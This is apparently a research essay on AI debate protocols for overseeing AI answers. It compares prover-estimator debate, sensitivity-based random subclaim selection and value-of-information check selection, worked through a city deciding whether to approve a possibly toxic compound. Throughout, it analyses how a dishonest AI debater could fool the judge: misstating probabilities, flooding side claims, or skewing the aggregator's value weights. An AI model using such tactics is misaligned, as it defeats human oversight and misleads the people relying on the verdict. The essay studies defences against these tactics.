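Other researchers have used value of information to choose checks, but without debaters. In *Best-of-Evidence* (2026), a system chooses among candidate answers by checking the claims they contain. It picks checks with a high estimated value for the resources they require and stops when no remaining check seems worthwhile. *Stop or Clarify?* (2026) applies a similar rule to fact-checking. Neither system faces an opponent who supplies false inputs to get a particular check dropped.

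The missing experiment would be fairly simple to run with language models. Researchers could give the same debaters a set of decisions with known cruxes and a fixed number of checks, and vary only whether the honest debater, the dishonest debater, the judge or a random draw picks the subclaim. They could count how often each method reaches the crux. They would need about 400 debates per method to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 50% one.

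## Choosing subclaims by a rule based on the argument's structure

Debaters and judges can both choose the wrong subclaim, so another approach is to fix the selection rule before the debate. The rule can reward one debater for finding the subclaim on which the other's estimate is most wrong, or it can select a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the argument's structure. Under either rule, a debater can't get a subclaim dropped just by stating a low probability.

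### Rewarding a debater for finding a false estimate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol for two debaters, first published in 2025 and corrected in July 2026. Alice, the prover, answers the main question and breaks it into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then picks the subclaim where she thinks Bob is most mistaken and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and the judge rules on the last one.

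At the last step, Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If she is right, she gains the difference between his probability and the truth, which is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. If she is wrong, she loses that amount. Bob's reward is the reverse. Suppose the last subclaim is that the compound is toxic. Both debaters believe the probability is 0.2, but Bob says 0.02. Alice says this is too low. She gains 0.98 if the compound is toxic and loses 0.02 if it is safe, for an average gain of 0.2 × 0.98 − 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.18. If Bob had said 0.2, her average gain would have been zero whichever direction she chose.

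Stating 0.02, which got the check dropped under the pruning rule, here gives Alice a reason to ask for it. Bob also loses 0.18 on average by lying, compared with 0.0324 under the quadratic scoring rule. But the reward doesn't depend on the stakes, so it works poorly for rare disasters. If Bob states a 1 in 5,000 risk as 1 in 100,000, Alice gains only 0.00019 on average by picking that subclaim. She would gain more by picking any subclaim on which Bob is wrong by one percentage point, even one about the taste of the water.

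The judge doesn't rule in the earlier rounds, so the rules test whether Bob's probabilities are consistent with each other. Suppose Bob gives the current claim a probability of 0.02. Alice says this is too low and breaks the claim into subclaims. Bob then has to give probabilities for those, including how they depend on one another. If his new probabilities imply 0.2 for the original claim, Alice gains 0.18 on average, multiplied by the weight of that round. Bob can avoid this loss by lying about the subclaims too, but then he has to keep lying in later rounds, closer to the judge's ruling. Each round has several times the weight of the one before, so exposing him late makes up for anything Alice lost earlier.

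The protocol was designed for obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can find the flaw. Suppose Alice gives a false argument with ten steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and nobody can tell which. Bob says that each step has a 10% chance of being the wrong one. If Alice picks a step and says Bob is too pessimistic about it, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten. Her average gain is zero because Bob's probabilities are correct, so he doesn't have to find the flaw.

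Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good enough Bob exists and needs only moderately more computation than Alice. However, their bound on his computation grows as 2 to the power 3*q* for *q* subclaims, a factor of about a billion for ten subclaims. Their procedure for constructing him also requires the true answers, so nobody could run it. In practice, developers would have to hope that training produces a similar Bob.

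In the only training experiment so far, *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters were trained on questions about long passages. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and the prover barely changed its behaviour. In a sample debate, the estimator assigned probabilities close to 0.5 to nearly everything, even though it had the passage. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, but they do not regard it as a refutation. The result is weak evidence about stronger models. The debates were also shallow and included no deliberately hidden flaws, and the estimator was trained on its Brier score instead of the protocol's own rewards.

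### What the stability condition excludes

An honest Alice can be sure of her reward only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. The 2025 version defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the earlier ones, which made its main theorem wrong. The corrected version uses each subclaim's overall probability.

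Suppose Alice gives an honest argument with ten steps, all true and all necessary. Bob can claim that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This gives the true conclusion a probability of zero, although his estimate for each step is off by only 0.1. He gave the same numbers honestly when the argument had a hidden flaw, so the rules reject both arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that some honest arguments fail as the safer error, since a dishonest Alice gains nothing from an unstable argument.

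Commenting on an earlier summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Beth Barnes objected that this rules out any proof that needs every step to be correct. She did not think the protocol should much change anyone's view of how serious obfuscated arguments are. Under the corrected definition, an argument that needs all of its *n* steps has ρ = *n*, so short arguments are allowed but long ones quickly become impractical.

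In the summary, Brown-Cohen and Irving say a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth. They leave open how often such evidence exists and whether a judge could tell it is independent.

### Picking a subclaim by sensitivity

Li and colleagues propose a simpler protocol in which nobody states a probability. Before the debate, everyone agrees on the aggregator, on the number of levels *d*, and on a limit ρ for how sensitive an argument may be. After Alice has answered the main question, each round has three steps:

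1. Alice breaks the current claim into subclaims and says whether each is true or false. She loses at once if the aggregator, applied to these answers, does not give the answer she is defending.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the result is above ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation. Alice has to defend her answer to it in the next round.

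After *d* rounds, the judge rules on the last subclaim. Alice wins if the ruling matches her answer.

The measure in the second step is called fractional block sensitivity. A group of subclaims is decisive if the conclusion would change were Alice wrong about all of them and right about the rest. Bob gives each subclaim *i* a weight *tᵢ* of zero or more, choosing the weights with the smallest total such that those in every decisive group add up to at least 1. That total is the fractional block sensitivity. He then picks each subclaim with probability equal to its weight divided by the total.

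This is a linear program, which computers solve routinely, although the number of decisive groups can be very large. Its dual is the problem of a liar who randomly chooses which decisive group to lie about, so that no single answer is likely to be false. If the sensitivity is 4, the liar can at best keep each answer's chance of being false down to 1/4, and Bob's weights guarantee him at least a 1/4 chance of picking a false answer. The two problems always have the same optimal value, so neither side can do better.

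Suppose the main claim is that most of 60 published studies support some method, and Alice says 40 do. The main claim requires 31, so it is false only if at least 10 of her 40 subclaims about these studies are false. Bob gives each of the 40 a weight of 1/10 and the other 20 a weight of zero. The weights add up to 4, so he picks each of the 40 with probability 1/40. If the main claim is false, he has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false subclaim. Picking uniformly from all 60 would guarantee only a one-in-six chance.

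If Alice says that only 31 studies support the method, one mistake changes the conclusion, so each of the 31 needs a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is 31. If the claim requires all of *n* subclaims to be true, each again has a weight of 1, and the sensitivity is *n*. With a limit of 4, Alice would lose either debate before anyone examined a study.

The mathematics predates AI debate. In *Quantum Certificate Complexity* (Aaronson, 2008), a verifier receives a claimed list of answers and checks entries at random. Kulkarni and Tal (2016), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, report that the number of checks needed equals the fractional block sensitivity, up to a constant factor.

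### How often the protocol catches a false answer

If Alice's answer to the current claim is false, her false answers to the subclaims form a decisive group, because correcting them would change the conclusion. The weights in this group add up to at least 1, and all the weights add up to at most ρ, so Bob picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice then has to defend that answer in the next round, where the same reasoning applies. Over *d* levels, the protocol catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*.

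With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, Alice has a 1 in 64 chance of losing a debate when her answer is false. An honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses, so if the debate is repeated, one loss is enough to discredit her answer. About 190 runs give a 95% chance of catching a false answer.

| Alice's argument at each of three levels | Sensitivity | Chance of catching a false answer in one run | Runs for a 95% chance | Claims at the bottom |
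|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, with 40 of 60 said to be true | 4 | 1 in 64 | 190 | 216,000 |
| Majority, with 31 of 60 said to be true | 31 | 1 in 29,791 | 89,000 | 216,000 |
| All of 10 must be true | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |

Random selection saves a great deal of checking for the first argument, but for the last, checking all 1,000 claims at the bottom would be quicker.

Li and colleagues prove that no other protocol that learns the judge's views only by asking can do much better. If every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the claims at the bottom are all different, a checker with an error rate of at most ε needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^*d* rulings from the judge. For an error rate of 5% and the same three levels, that is 58 rulings. The bound holds even if the checker sees the whole argument and has an honest debater's help, because a liar can spread the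 false answers so that each ruling has at most a 1 in 64 chance of exposing one.

Bob only has to understand how the answers combine, not know which one is false. This is a big advantage over earlier debates, in which the honest side had to find the flaw. The guarantee also covers every question, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees correct answers only on most questions of a given kind. But a false answer can still win a single run with probability up to 63/64. If Alice cares only about winning, she does slightly better by being honest, but if she also wants the city to approve the compound, she may decide that lying is worth the risk.

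### What changes when the prior no longer matters

In the city's case, suppose Alice recommends approval, which is worth 10 points if the compound is safe. She also makes 28 side claims about price, taste and delivery, each of which would subtract 1 point if false. Approval is wrong if the compound is toxic or if at least 11 side claims are false. Bob gives toxicity a weight of 1 and each side claim a weight of 1/11, for a total of about 3.5, so he picks toxicity 28% of the time and each side claim less than 3% of the time.

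No debater can change these figures by misstating the probability of toxicity, because the calculation doesn't use it. Any subclaim that could change the verdict alone is a decisive group, so it has a weight of at least 1, and Bob picks it with probability at least 1/ρ. With a limit of 4, he therefore has at least a one in four chance of picking toxicity, whether a debater puts its probability at 0.2 or 0.0001. Flooding is also less effective than if Bob picked evenly from the 29 subclaims. If Alice listed more than 33 side claims of this kind, the sensitivity would rise above 4 and she would lose.

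But ignoring the prior can make the rule reject sound arguments. Suppose someone names ten far-fetched disasters, each with a one in a billion chance of happening and each bad enough to make approval wrong. Each needs a weight of 1, so the sensitivity is at least 10, and a sound argument for approval fails a limit of 4. The pruning rule would have dropped all ten disasters unless the losses were enormous.

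The weights also don't reflect how much a mistake matters. If a high price made approval worth −1 point, the price alone would change the verdict, and Bob would have to give it a weight of 1, the same as toxicity. In a value-of-information calculation, approving at the high price would be a 1-point mistake and approving a toxic compound a 90-point one.

### False weights in the aggregator

The aggregator converts points into a verdict, so a debater who helps to write it can still misstate the value weights, but structural selection makes this harder to exploit. Under the pruning rule, a debater could get toxicity dropped by saying that approving a toxic compound loses 9 points instead of 90. Under structural selection, toxicity would stay in, because a loss of 9 points is still worse than rejecting the compound. Toxicity therefore still changes the verdict, and Bob still gives it a weight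 of 1.

To take away that protection, Alice has to claim that approval is worthwhile even if the compound is toxic. Suppose she persuades the others to value approval of a toxic compound at +1 point, on the grounds that the treatment's other benefits outweigh the illnesses. Toxicity alone then can't change the verdict, so if nothing else is in dispute, the toxicity claim has zero weight and Bob never picks it. Alice doesn't have to lie about the facts, because the aggregator will recommend approval even if she admits that the compound is toxic.

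Residents are much more likely to notice this claim than a loss of 9 points, since it amounts to saying that the city should knowingly poison its water. But they can object only if they see the aggregator. The protocol requires everyone to agree on the aggregator at the start, and it should use the residents' value weights rather than the debaters' from that point.

A subclaim missing from Alice's list can't be selected either. Li and colleagues require that correct answers to the subclaims always lead to a correct conclusion, so a list that leaves out toxicity breaks their rules, but someone has to notice the omission. The rules let the aggregator reject any breakdown that is hard to verify, which is safe but excludes some sound arguments. A judge who doesn't know that a compound can damage the kidneys might still accept a list that covers only the liver.

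### Yes-or-no answers

Alice has to call each subclaim true or false, but the honest answer about toxicity is "20% likely". If nobody knows whether the compound is toxic, even an honest Alice will sometimes answer wrongly and lose. She could instead defend the claim that, on present evidence, the probability of toxicity is below the decision threshold of 0.1. The judge can rule on that from the evidence, although this is difficult when probabilities are very small.

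Even a correct ruling would not settle whether the city should run a check. If the probability is 0.05, Alice's claim is true and approval is the better choice on present evidence, but learning whether the compound is toxic is still worth 4.5 points. The protocol tests whether an answer follows from what the debaters know, whereas value of information measures how much the city would gain by learning something that nobody in the debate knows yet.

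The protocol also doesn't fit numerical conclusions, such as how many points approval is worth. *Fractional certificates for bounded functions* (Lovett and Zhang, 2022) extends some of the underlying mathematics to functions whose output can be any number in a fixed range. A debate protocol might be able to build on that, but the paper is about quantum computing and doesn't offer one.

### Correct arguments that fail the test

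The limit on sensitivity restricts claims of safety the most. To show that the compound is safe, Alice has to rule out all ten routes to harm, so her argument has a sensitivity of 10. To show that it is toxic, a debater only has to establish one route. If the debater says that the compound damages the liver and harms nothing else, the conclusion depends only on the liver claim, so the sensitivity is 1 and the debate goes straight to that claim. With a limit of 4, the protocol can therefore confirm that a compound is dangerous, but it cannot confirm that one is safe by this kind of argument.

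This favours caution, but if the compound is safe and the city rejects it because the only available argument was too sensitive, the city loses 10 points. Raising the limit to 10 would allow that argument, but the chance of catching a lie would fall to one in ten at each level.

Alice may be able to find a more robust argument. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies a single AI system whose answer a judge can verify with a few random checks, provided the answer would survive a small share of errors. It suggests adding redundancy, for instance by putting the same question to several people and taking the majority answer. Suppose nine studies each tested whether the compound causes any harm, and all nine found it safe. The majority verdict would change only if at least five were wrong, so the sensitivity is 9/5, or 1.8. If the verdict were wrong, a random check would therefore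 find a false result at least five times in nine. But if the laboratories all used the same faulty test, the judge might see nothing wrong with any of the nine studies.

Redundancy helps less when the ten routes need ten different tests. Repeating each test makes its result more reliable, but the compound is still safe only if all ten results are clear.

For arguments that can't avoid this, an older protocol doesn't use recursion. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. The opponent can then look for a flaw anywhere in it, and the judge rules on only a few steps, however long the argument is. This suits arguments in which every step matters. One of the paper's examples is a legal contract, where a single misplaced comma can lose millions of dollars.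 But the debaters have to produce and read everything, which recursive debate was supposed to avoid.

### Value of information above a guaranteed minimum

Structural selection is a poor replacement for value of information when the inputs are honest. In the example with 28 side claims, a random pick lands on toxicity 28% of the time, so the city gains 0.28 × 8 − 2, or 0.24 points. With a correct calculation, it would check toxicity every time and gain 6.

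A debate could use the argument's structure to guarantee every subclaim a minimum chance of being chosen, and let value of information decide the rest. Statisticians use a similar method to estimate how often rare failures occur. They mostly test cases that a model predicts are risky, then correct for the uneven selection. If the model wrongly rates a dangerous case as safe, they may never test it, so they mix the model's choices with a fixed distribution. *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) writes the mixture as α*p* + (1 − α)*q*, where *p* is the fixed distribution and *q* is the model's. However wrong the model is, every case keeps at least α times its chance under *p*. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) describes the trade-off: relying more on the model concentrates tests where it predicts failures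 but makes coverage less even.

In a debate, *p* would be Bob's structural probabilities and *q* would be the choice that value of information recommends. Suppose the debate would always go to the toxicity subclaim if the inputs were honest, and never if they were false.

| Share of choices made by structure | Chance of examining toxicity, honest inputs | Chance of examining toxicity, false inputs |
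|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 20% | 86% | 6% |
| 50% | 64% | 14% |
| 100% | 28% | 28% |

A debate with several levels should use one randomly chosen method throughout each run, rather than choosing again at every step. With a sensitivity of 4, three levels and an even split, tossing a coin at every step halves the guarantee three times, to 1 in 512, and a 95% chance of catching a false answer takes about 1,530 runs. Tossing one coin at the start of each run gives a guarantee of 1 in 128, and about 380 runs are enough. Using value of information in half the runs then at most doubles the number needed, even if every input to it is false.

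The guaranteed minimum is probably most useful for choosing audits. Suppose the city audits one subclaim in a tenth of its debates. If it picks among the 29 subclaims with equal probability, it audits toxicity in about 0.3% of debates, and under the quadratic rule it needs a maximum charge of about 9,000 wins to deter a debater from stating 0.02 instead of 0.2. If it uses the structural probabilities, it audits toxicity in 2.8% of debates, and a maximum charge of about 1,100 wins is enough. That is still very large, but it is an eighth of the other charge and requires no extra audits.
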